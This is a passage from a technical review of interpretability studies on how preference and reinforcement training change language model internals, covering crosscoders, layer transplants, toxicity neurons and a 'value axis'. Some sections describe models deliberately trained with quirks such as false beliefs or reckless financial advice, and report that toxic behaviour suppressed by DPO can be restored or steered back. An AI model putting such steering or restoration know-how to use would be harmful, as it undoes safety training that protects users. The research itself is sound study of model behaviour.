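If the lengths are 2 for chat and 0.2 for base, Δ is ½ · (1 + 1.8/2) = 0.95. Equal lengths give 0.5. By convention, a feature is called "chat-only" if Δ is above 0.9, "base-only" if it is below 0.1 and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### How training creates false chat-only features

Early crosscoders found many chat-only features, and researchers took them to be concepts that tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues showed that many of these features are artifacts of the crosscoder's training method. To discourage the use of many features, the original method applies an L1 penalty of f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to each active feature. This penalty causes two kinds of error.

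In "complete shrinkage", the penalty removes the base direction of a feature that is weak but present in the base model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.45 in the base model, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty equal to the direction's length. The best length is the true strength minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. The chat direction gets length 0.5 and the base direction gets zero, so Δ is exactly 1, although the base model has the feature at nearly half the chat model's strength.

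In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature whose directions both have length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each of length 1, also add 2 when both are active. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version, and the team found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

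To detect these errors, the team calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only direction best explained each model's activations. The ratio of the base amount to the chat amount is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one that both models use equally. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.45. To tell which of the two errors occurred, they also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed.

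They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed. Most of the chat-only features from a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK passed. BatchTopK keeps only the most active features across a batch of texts, here about 100 per token on average, and doesn't directly penalize the length of feature directions. Training therefore has no pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero, and splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited places instead of one. The team saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

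### What the surviving features do

Some of the surviving features relate to values. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, such as a user's remark about disliking French people, but not to a question about building a bomb. Several others relate to different triggers for refusal. Many more concern the conversation itself: jokes, requests to summarise or rewrite, the requested length of an answer, and false statements by the user. One feature activated at 57 when a user asked Gemma when it had been scared, and at 16 when the user asked when people are scared. Minder and colleagues present these as examples and don't count how many features concern values, so we can't tell what share of the change value-related features represent.

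To measure these features' effects, the team fed base activations from layer 13 into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then replaced the base version of chosen features with the chat version and used KL divergence to measure how close the output came to the normal chat model's. Replacing every feature closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens tested. Over those nine tokens, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the less specific half closed 6%. The features therefore affect the chat model's output, especially at the start of an answer.

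The dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the chat activations, and over whole answers this part restored slightly more of the chat model's behaviour than the reconstructed part did. Any value-related information in the unreconstructed part would not appear in a list of the dictionary's features.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. When the researchers transplanted the complete chat activations at these tokens alone, they recovered as much chat behaviour as the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more. The chat model may gather information about a request at these positions and use it to determine its response. But a base model has had little or no training on these tokens, so any training that introduced them would probably change its activations there. Features at these tokens are therefore weak evidence that tuning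 changed how the model represents moral content in ordinary text.

Minder and colleagues point out that the crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one that has become active in new situations. Gemma's chat version reflects all of its post-training, so studying it doesn't isolate the preference stage. Researchers have since applied crosscoders to six preference objectives, which comes closer to doing so.

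### Newer crosscoders

BatchTopK crosscoders still tend to miss differences between models because each feature learns to reconstruct both models' activations, which favours shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this by dividing the dictionary in advance into features for model A, for model B and for both. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually made more false identifications.

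A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B using a shared feature dictionary found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and Qwen features for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly. The features are clearly value-laden, but the two models come from different companies and had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't show whether either company's preference tuning created them.

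Dividing the dictionary in advance also makes the length test meaningless, because every feature reserved for one model has zero length in the other by design. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call software tools through reinforcement learning, using feedback from running the tools. On a map of the divided dictionary, the features reserved for the tuned model formed a separate cluster. In an ordinary crosscoder of the same size, the features most biased towards the tuned model were scattered among the rest. The team concluded that the division itself had caused the separation.

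Steering a single reserved feature raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, which is strong evidence that the feature affects behaviour. However, just passing the tuned model's activations through the crosscoders raised the rate of correct calls from 19% to 50% on average. An accurate reconstruction would have left the rate at 19%, so the crosscoders themselves changed the model's behaviour.

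Crosscoders can also miss small changes. If tuning affects only a rare topic, representing that change barely improves the overall reconstruction, so a standard crosscoder uses its limited capacity for common features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a training term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only features not reserved for shared content. They tested it on ten models, each deliberately trained to have a specific quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. The modified crosscoder found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten, while standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on about half.

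As a check, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means that a feature's vectors are equally long in both copies, every feature outside the shared set scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not invent differences. In the experiments on models trained on harmful advice, steering the original model with the recovered feature also produced harmful answers. As with refusal in base models, the original model's later layers could already respond to a direction that the model seldom or never produced by itself.

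### Tracking features through reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed the same features throughout training. For each layer they studied, they trained one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all later checkpoints, then kept it fixed. Each feature therefore refers to the same direction at every stage, so researchers can track its average activation over time.

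The reward came from a program rather than human preferences. The program gave a point when the model's answer to a mathematics problem was numerically correct and enclosed in a required format. The main starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was already an assistant, although the paper calls it the base model. The study shows how reinforcement learning can change activations, but it isn't evidence about RLHF or values.

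Across 13 checkpoints, the largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. The features that grew most represented arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Those that shrank represented connecting words and the objects and units in the problems. As with tuning for translation, the late-layer change did not depend on moral content. The dictionary left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so other changes may have gone unnoticed.

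The team then added the directions of the growing features to layer 27 of the starting model. According to the paper's abstract, this recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The published results for the main steering test follow.

| Condition | Correct and in required format | Correct in any format | Used required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
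| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training raised the rewarded score by 12.5 points, and steering at strength 10 raised it by 14.2, or 114% of the gain from training. The 80% figure doesn't follow from this table, and the confidence intervals for the steered and trained models overlap widely. More importantly, both interventions mainly got the model to present its answers in the right format, while its ability to reach the correct answer changed much less.

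Longer training did raise the share of correct maths answers in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. Du, Tang and colleagues also identified a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on one test from 35.8% to 24.2%, but activating them in the untrained model recovered only about 6 points of a gain of roughly 34. A model can thus depend on features that are not enough to produce the behaviour when added to another model. The same could be true of moral features, so a failed transplant doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

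### The claim that alignment sits in one layer

Chaudhury's *Alignment is Localized* comes closest to the claim that preference training reorganises the middle of a model. Chaudhury took 80 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked one answer in each pair as better for being helpful or harmless. For each pair, Chaudhury calculated Llama-3.2-1B's log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one, then measured how much this margin grew after replacing the activations at one layer with those of the instruct version. The margin grew most when the replaced activations came from the middle of the 16 layers, while replacing those at early or late layers had little effect.

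Chaudhury also reports that a regression singled out layer 8, and that a transplant at layer 9 using only four directions worked as well as the full one. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is localised, directional and low-rank.

Besides the confusion between SFT and DPO described earlier, a more basic difficulty with the study is what a transplant at one layer does.

The residual stream after layer 8 contains everything that the layers up to that point have computed. Replacing the base model's stream with the tuned model's at every token therefore creates a hybrid with tuned layers through layer 8 and base layers above it. The effect of the replacement reflects all the tuned layers up to that point together.

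Suppose the tuned model's margin is 16 units higher than the base model's, and each of the 16 layers contributes one unit. A transplant after the first layer raises the margin by 1, one after the eighth raises it by 8, and one after the last raises it by 16. The curve peaks at the last layer even though every layer contributes equally. To estimate what one layer adds, we subtract the result for the layer before it, which gives 1 at every layer.

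When activations are transplanted after the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix come from the base model, so the hybrid should behave almost exactly like the tuned model. Laubrock (2026) confirmed this in *Represented but misread*. When all the layers came from one checkpoint and only the output stage or the embeddings came from another, the hybrid scored within 0.05 of the checkpoint that supplied the layers in 15 of 16 cases. The largest difference was 0.12.

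### Why the late effects should not be weak

Chaudhury's late effects may be weak because the instruct model hardly favoured the preferred answers more than the base model did. If so, the total difference between the models would be small, and so would the effect of a late transplant. But the large effect in the middle layers would then exceed that total difference, so it couldn't measure how much alignment had been transferred.

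Chaudhury reports that the reverse transplant, from the base model into the instruct model, changed the margin very little, and interprets this as a one-way flow of alignment information. But after the last layer, transplants in the two directions should change the margin by nearly equal and opposite amounts. If both changes are small there, the simplest explanation is that the two models' margins were similar to begin with.

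The choice of tokens could also explain the pattern. If Chaudhury replaced the activation only at the last token of the prompt, a transplant in a late layer could affect little beyond the first token of the answer. A transplant in an earlier layer could influence the rest of the answer through the layers above it. Transplants in late layers would then have weak effects in any model, whichever layers tuning had changed. The paper does not specify which tokens were replaced, or whether the transplant covered the whole residual stream or only what one layer added to it.

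The size of the effect is suspicious too. At layer 9, the margin increased by 160.3 on average. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is 1.6 per token, enough to change the odds at every token by a factor of five. The hybrid may have partly lost the ability to predict text. If every token lost 4 units of log-probability and the rejected answer was 40 tokens longer than the preferred one, the margin would rise by 160 regardless of the answers' content. Chaudhury doesn't state whether the log-probabilities were adjusted for length.

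A control with random noise counts against this explanation, because replacing the activations with noise barely changed the margin. But that result is odd, since overwriting a layer with noise would normally ruin a model's predictions and change the margin considerably. The paper doesn't report the strength of the noise, so we can't tell what the control rules out.

### The regression and the four directions

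Chaudhury measured the distance between the two models' activations at each of the 16 layers and used these distances to predict the gain from patching. The regression used LASSO, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient (−0.18), meaning that pairs with a larger difference at that layer had slightly smaller gains. Chaudhury interprets this as a sign that layer 8 is important for alignment, but the result does not support the idea that a larger change at layer 8 makes the model more aligned.

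The predictor is also a distance with no direction, so a shift towards helpfulness and an equally long shift towards rudeness would have the same value. If the gains are in the same units as the average of 160, the coefficient is also tiny, since a one-standard-deviation increase in distance would predict a fall of only 0.18.

The selection of a single layer is weak evidence. The residual stream carries most differences forward, so the distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated. When predictors are strongly correlated, LASSO often keeps one and drops the others, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. With 80 pairs and 16 predictors, Chaudhury would need to repeat the regression on resampled data to show that layer 8 is a stable choice. The paper also doesn't make clear which layer's transplant produced the gains that the regression predicts.

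The claim about four directions has a similar problem. Chaudhury broke the instruct model's activations at layer 9 into components and transplanted only the four strongest. The margin rose by 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full transplant. The share of variance these four components hold is about 15% in the text, but the table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. If the table is right, the transplant is nearly a full copy and the result is unsurprising. A share of 15% would make the result striking, but it would also strengthen the suspicion that the hybrid was damaged, because four numbers per token can hardly convey what a text is about.

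To test whether alignment is low-rank, Chaudhury should have decomposed the difference between the two models rather than the instruct model's activations. The strongest components of those activations may describe features that the base model shares, such as the average activation or the position in the text.

Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covered only one model family and part of one dataset. Even without those limits, it wouldn't establish that layer 8 contains preference alignment. The middle-layer peak may reflect something real about how the two models fit together, but the published details are not enough to tell.

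### How to isolate one layer

A better experiment would put the tuned weights of a single layer into the base model. That layer would then receive the base model's normal input, so any effect would start there. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats transplanted activations as evidence of how information flows and where it can be restored, and transplanted weights as evidence of where a change originates. A layer could still matter only in combination with others, so the experimenter should also put the base version of that layer into the tuned model.

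Transplants of the whole residual stream remain useful if researchers report the complete curve, including both ends, and examine the change from each layer to the next. Comparing pairs of answers of equal length would remove the length problem. Noise should be as large as the real difference between the models' activations, and transplanting activations from a model tuned on something irrelevant, such as code, would show how much of the effect tuning of any kind can produce.

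### Larger models and crossed layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used a more informative design on five pairs of base and instruct models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and tested all four combinations of base or instruct lower layers with base or instruct upper layers. At the first token where the two complete models disagreed, Zhou measured how far each combination favoured the instruct model's choice, in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A rise of 1 in the difference between two logits multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

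Replacing the base model's upper layers with the instruct model's increased this preference by 0.76 logits when the lower layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the instruct model. The changes in the upper layers thus have about three times as much effect when paired with the lower layers they were trained with. The difference, 1.68 logits overall, ranged from 1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B across the five families.

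Zhou repeated the test with the cut at other depths. The difference was 1.67 at 40% of the depth, 1.15 at 80%, 0.84 at 90% and 0.34 when only the final layer was above the cut. These results suggest that important changes lie both below 40% of the depth and well above the middle. If tuning mattered only in one middle layer, the difference would vanish for every cut above that layer, because swapping the layers above it would do nothing. The results also show no sign of a wholesale rotation of activations, because correcting for the best-fitting rotation barely changed the average, from 1.61 to 1.62.

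Some kinds of tuning behave differently. On mathematics prompts, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, raised the preference for the model's own choice by 3.43 logits when combined with the base model's lower layers and by 3.28 when combined with its own lower layers. A large change in the upper layers can therefore take effect without tuned lower layers. Further training of the same base model on code or biomedical text produced differences close to zero on general prompts.

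In the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which start from the same base model, the difference was 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after the final stage. The increases would be consistent with preference training making the upper and lower layers more dependent on each other. But each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model at different tokens, so the three figures don't describe the same decisions, and Zhou declines to attribute the increases to particular stages.

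A controlled experiment suggests that such a pattern may have little to do with values. Zhou trained two copies of a model to give identical answers in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed order, using ordinary instructions for one copy and invented codes for the other. Learning the codes made the upper layers more dependent on the tuned lower layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The answers were the same, so the difference came from how they were requested. Only 150 of the 600 prompts used for the five released pairs concerned safety, and even on those the first disagreement could be about wording or layout.

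*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a related test of what happens after SFT, which combined the earlier layers of an SFT checkpoint with the later layers of the final model, and the reverse, at 31 boundaries. For the signal that carries a digit in addition, neither checkpoint's later layers clearly worked better with their own earlier layers than with the other's. At layer 27, the effect in the final model differed from that in the SFT model by −0.022 nats, with a confidence interval from −0.267 to 0.173. The test used about 15 pairs of problems, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

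### Changed answers from unchanged information

Laubrock used transplants to test whether tuning changes what a model represents or how it turns that representation into an answer. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Linear probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all the models, but several base models' answers reflected this distinction only after post-training. This resembles model D in the earlier two-dimensional example, where the separation between good and bad stayed the same but the later layers used it differently.

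To find where the change occurred, Laubrock transplanted activations only at the statement's tokens or only at the tokens after it. From the middle layers upward, the improvement transferred with activations from the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In the lower layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested, so tuning had changed the representation of the statement to some extent. A researcher who measured only the last token of the prompt would have seen a large change in the upper layers and could have mistaken it for a new representation of truth.

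Tuning could also make answers worse. When models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI, post-training reduced the sensitivity of their answers by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. This drop arose during SFT, before any preference optimisation, in the two models with checkpoints suitable for tracing it.

Laubrock then fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 conversations, both with and without about 2,000 additional examples that correctly judged who had written a news text. The additional examples improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages, so that it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little. A small amount of training can reverse a model's judgements on one kind of text while leaving the underlying information almost intact. Comparing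 how well the two versions separate the texts would hardly reveal this reversal.

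## Preference-training experiments with a known target: toxicity and word choice

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of preference training, which most comparisons of released models cannot. Researchers train a copy of a model with DPO towards a single chosen target, then compare it with the original. The two best-studied targets are less toxic text and a favourite word. In both cases, DPO changed the activations as well as the behaviour. The toxicity studies found many small changes spread through the network, while the neurons that promote toxic text remained. The word-choice study found that a model's activations indicated more confidence after it had used its favourite word. Neither target is close to a moral value, so these experiments are better evidence of how DPO works than of how it affects values.

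### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters. They focused on the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. A block contains thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum:

output = m₁ · v₁ + m₂ · v₂ + …

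Here m is a neuron's activity on the current text, and v is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by m. Researchers call v a "value vector", but the name has nothing to do with moral values, so "output vector" is clearer here.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, the team trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments from GPT-2's last-layer activations with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors corresponded to swear words and insults when translated into words. The team also gave GPT-2 prompts known to provoke very toxic continuations, and an automated tool scored the toxicity of those continuations from 0 to 1. Subtracting one toxic output vector from the last layer lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305.

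The team generated the preference data automatically, without human comparisons. In each of 24,576 pairs, the preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia. The rejected text came from a method that used the toxicity probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic wording. After DPO, the toxicity score fell to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama 2.

The weights hardly changed after tuning, and every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons kept their output vectors but became less active. In GPT-2, DPO had added a fairly constant offset to the residual stream, which moved it away from the patterns that activate these neurons.

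Most of this offset came from neurons in earlier layers that were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has an activation slightly below zero. If its activation is −0.1 and training moves its output vector by −0.02 along some direction, its contribution in that direction rises by 0.002. Thousands of these small changes can add up to shift the residual stream.

Whether a uniform shift affects behaviour depends on what the later layers respond to. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the shift had no effect because the later layers used only the unshifted coordinate. In GPT-2, it does affect behaviour because it changes the input to the toxic neurons, which become active only when their input is high enough.

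Llama 2 showed no such offset. Its neurons have an extra component called a gate, which can block their output. After DPO, the gates of the toxic neurons were mostly closed. Lee and colleagues concluded that in both models DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, so they could partly or fully restore the toxic behaviour without retraining.

### Many small shifts

In two studies, reduced activity in toxic neurons accounted for less than a third of DPO's effect on toxicity. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) found that deactivating these neurons accounted for 31.8% of the reduction. Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They trained four models on Lee's pairs, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% (in Gemma-2-2B)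 and 24% (in GPT-2 medium) of DPO's effect.

Yang and colleagues then looked at every neuron in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron whose output vector points towards toxic text contributes less toxicity when its activity falls, and a neuron whose vector points away from toxic text contributes less when its activity rises. The team divided each kind by whether the neuron's activity was positive or negative before training, which gave four groups. Together, the groups contained every neuron that contributed less toxicity after DPO, including many of the toxic neurons. The table shows the toxicity scores after the team copied the activity of different sets of neurons from the DPO model into the original.

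| Copied into the original model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |
| For comparison: the DPO model itself | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

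Copying all four groups reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect.

Many small changes can together outweigh a few large ones. Suppose a model has 250 toxic neurons, and DPO reduces each one's output along the toxicity direction by 0.01, for a total reduction of 2.5. The model's other 450,000 neurons each change by only 0.001. If 235,000 of them shift away from toxicity and 215,000 shift toward it, their net reduction is 235 − 215 = 20. The toxic neurons then account for only 11% of the total reduction of 22.5, although each changed ten times as much as an ordinary neuron.

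Yang and colleagues also showed that small changes are enough to reduce toxicity without any training. They selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe's direction or its opposite, and changed each one's activity by 1%. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models. Text quality dropped slightly, as measured by overlap with reference passages from Wikipedia, which fell by 5% to 13%.

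### Selecting the neurons that helped

The test of the four groups was biased towards success, because the groups included every neuron that wrote less toxicity after training and excluded every neuron that wrote more. In the sum above, copying only the helpful neurons would give a reduction of 237.5, more than ten times the true net change. Even training that changed the activations at random would leave about half the neurons writing less toxicity, and copying only that half would probably lower the score too.

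This concern is serious because Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (coefficients between 0.001 and 0.004) between the change in a neuron's activity and how closely its output vector aligned with the toxicity probe. They describe the shifts as largely random. A useful control would be to tune the same model on neutral text, select neurons by the same rule and copy their activity.

Some of the change must be systematic, since DPO did make the models less toxic. Between 51.8% and 58.5% of neurons wrote less toxicity, depending on the model. Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest share, has about 240,000 of these neurons. If each neuron's contribution to toxicity rose or fell independently at random, the share would almost always be within 0.3 percentage points of 50%. Neurons in a real network don't change independently, so this calculation overstates the certainty, but it shows that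 a slight imbalance can be meaningful across so many neurons.

The reduction in toxicity grew with depth, and roughly the first ten layers contributed almost nothing. This fits the claim that preference training acts mainly on the middle and upper layers. But the team notes that part of the trend may arise because they trained their probe on the last layer. The direction it found there may be a poor measure of toxicity in early layers such as the fifth.

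Toxicity may not be a single direction. In GPT-2, the team split it into three directions, roughly corresponding to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the neurons' output vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another. The division of neurons into four groups therefore depends on using a single probe for toxicity.

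### A nearly uniform shift from broader preferences

Toxic and ordinary text differ in an obvious way, so DPO might need only a simple change to separate them. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to Llama-2-7B with two broader collections of human preferences about assistants' answers. For each new prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the tuned model's. Most of these differences had a cosine similarity well above 0.9 with their average, so DPO seemed to have added nearly the same vector to the activation for every prompt.

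Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO changes a model's behaviour but not its beliefs, and leaves its internal organisation largely intact. If so, a DPO-trained model would resemble model A in the two-dimensional example, where everything moved by the same amount, so the contrast between good and bad stayed the same.

However, the same shift on every prompt could not account for much of what a preference-tuned model does. Adding a constant vector just before the output matrix changes each word's score by a fixed amount. If it raises the score of "Sure" by 2 on a request for a recipe, it also raises it by 2 on a request for help with a fraud, so it can't make the model more willing to help with one and less willing to help with the other. The part of the change that varies between prompts may therefore be important, and it isn't necessarily small. If the change on one prompt has a cosine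 of 0.95 with the average change, the part at right angles to the average still has 31% of the length of the whole change.

Raina and colleagues also report that subtracting the average vector from the tuned model's activations nearly restored the original behaviour. This adds little to the first result, because if tuning moved every prompt's activation by nearly that vector, subtracting it must bring the activation close to where it started.

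The paper's theoretical argument is similarly limited because it treats the preferred and rejected answers as two single tokens that follow from the same activation. Real answers contain many tokens, each with its own activation, and the DPO gradient also reaches the weights in all the layers below. The measured shift is therefore better evidence than the derivation, but it comes from the final layer of one model family, so it can't establish that the middle layers kept their organisation.

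### What the value axis measures

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, chose a target with no moral content. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how likely the current course of action is to succeed. A chess program, for example, assigns a high value to a position it estimates will lead to a win.

To find a direction for this kind of value in Qwen3-8B, the researchers used a guessing game. The player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the only feedback is +1 or −1. After finding the rule, the player receives a new paragraph and satisfies the rule on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games in Qwen's style, which let the researchers control when the player discovered the rule.

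Suppose the player's first rewrite after the discovery is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The answer meets the rule only once the dash appears. Jiang and colleagues subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average activation after it, then averaged these differences over all the games to get the value axis. To score a new text, they calculated the cosine between the axis and the activation at each token, then took the average.

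They mainly used layer 21 of 36. In games with 25 new rules, a randomly chosen token after the decisive one scored higher on the axis than a randomly chosen token before it more than 95% of the time, at both layer 21 and layer 22. The direction of the axis changed sharply after layer 13, so the team thinks the representation emerges in the middle layers. Steering had similar effects at several later layers, so although layer 21 is a convenient place to measure value, the model represents it at other layers too.

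Tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly reflect position. Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the results of tests outside the game. Correct programs usually scored higher on the axis than versions with errors, and solutions to competition mathematics problems scored lower when the model stopped to reconsider. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say its answer was correct and less likely to change course.

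### Fifty models with a favourite word

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B with DPO, each to choose a particular word from a list of four or five. One list contained "dolphin", "broccoli", "bolt cutter" and "accordion". They tested each version on 160 lists with unfamiliar alternatives. For every list, they put each word in turn in the assistant's answer and measured which scored highest on the value axis.

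| Measurement | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| Preferred word scores highest on the axis | 21% | 36.2% |
| Avoided word scores lowest on the axis | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The preferred word's ranking rose in 44 of the 50 versions, although the training objective does not refer to the axis. In ten further models that the team trained to avoid a word (last row), the effect was in the expected direction but smaller.

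The models' choices changed much more than the axis did. After DPO, the models chose the preferred word in 88% of trials, but that word scored highest on the axis in only 36.2%. So in at least half of the trials, the models chose the preferred word even though another option scored higher. The change on the axis accompanies the new preference but can't be its main cause.

The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences. The team wrote 20 sentences for each word, such as one about cruise ship entertainers who play the accordion, and measured the word's score before and after training. The preferred word's score rose about 25 times as much as the scores of the other 49 words. The effect was therefore specific to the trained word, but the ratio doesn't mean the effect was large, because the other words' scores hardly changed.

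The researchers then asked 20 of the tuned models to solve programming problems using a given word in the names of functions and variables. When the given word was the model's preferred word, the programs had fewer lines, comments and type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds). Avoided words had the opposite effect, and other words had neither effect. Steering the original model towards high value had also shortened its programs, so the researchers suggest that the preferred word made the model more confident in its code.

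Answer length is another possible explanation. If the training answers consisted of only the chosen word, as in the team's test example, DPO may have linked the preferred word with very short answers and weakened that link for the avoided word. This could produce the same pattern in the programs without any change in confidence. Training the models to use the preferred word in long, detailed answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

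### Confidence or desirability

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, and they argue that a higher score doesn't mean the model has come to like the word. In a check on ten of the models, when the preferred word was in the assistant's answer, it scored highest in 24.1% of trials before DPO and 35.9% after. When the word was in the user's list, the figure rose only from 19.3% to 20.2%. If the axis measured how desirable a word was, we would expect the preferred word to score higher in both places.

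Similarly, steering an option in the user's list towards high value did not make the original model choose it more often. But another direction, which the team called the boundary axis, did behave like a measure of desirability. They built it by comparing the paragraph written after the first +1 with the paragraph that received that +1. After DPO, the preferred word ranked highest on this axis more often in both the user's list and the assistant's answer. Steering an option along the axis made the original model choose it more often, 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%.

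The boundary axis is therefore closer to a preference than the value axis is, and DPO changed it too. The team interprets it as a general sense of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. This differs from a moral value, since users can approve of bad answers. The finding also comes from ten models, and the boundary axis has passed far fewer tests than the value axis.

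These changes may not require any new structure in the model. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) used rewards in an emotionally neutral maze instead of preferences between answers. It found that training drew on the base model's existing representation of how well things are going for the system, relative to its goals. If DPO works the same way, training on a favourite word would make that word activate an existing representation of success. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their axis exists before post-training. They found that supervised fine-tuning raised the axis scores of answers in the subject it covered, so a rise in scores is not by itself evidence of preference training.

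### From toxicity and word choice to values

The experiments mostly measured vocabulary, although reducing toxicity is a realistic goal of preference training and insulting people can be a moral matter. The tokens nearest to the toxicity probes were largely swear words. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the difference between five swear words and five friendly words, including "thanks" and "peace", and still reduced toxicity by a similar amount. Such a measure might rate swearing between friends as more toxic than a polite argument for cruelty.

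The results should carry over best to preferences that depend on an equally clear surface cue. If the preferred answers in a dataset nearly always contain an apology, DPO could probably raise the probability of apologies through many small shifts and leave the rest of the model unchanged. There is less reason to expect this when a preference depends on weighing one consideration against another, as in the earlier case of the nurse with the unapproved painkiller. Both the preferred and the rejected answer could mention suffering and rules in the same calm tone, so a shift away from certain words would not separate them.

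Favourite words make a good control, although they don't show how a model represents morality. DPO can make "accordion" score higher on the value axis, so a similar rise for honest answers after RLHF is not enough to show that the model has come to value honesty. A researcher would also have to show that the change affects the model's choices when honesty has a downside.

The team also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 57,432 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. In the tuned model, questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China scored very low, and politically sensitive prompts were rarest among the highest-scoring prompts. The base model did not show this pattern. The low scores are consistent with a low estimate of how well the model will answer such questions, which is different from a political opinion. The comparison also covers all of Qwen's post-training, not just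 preference tuning.

### From small DPO runs to full RLHF

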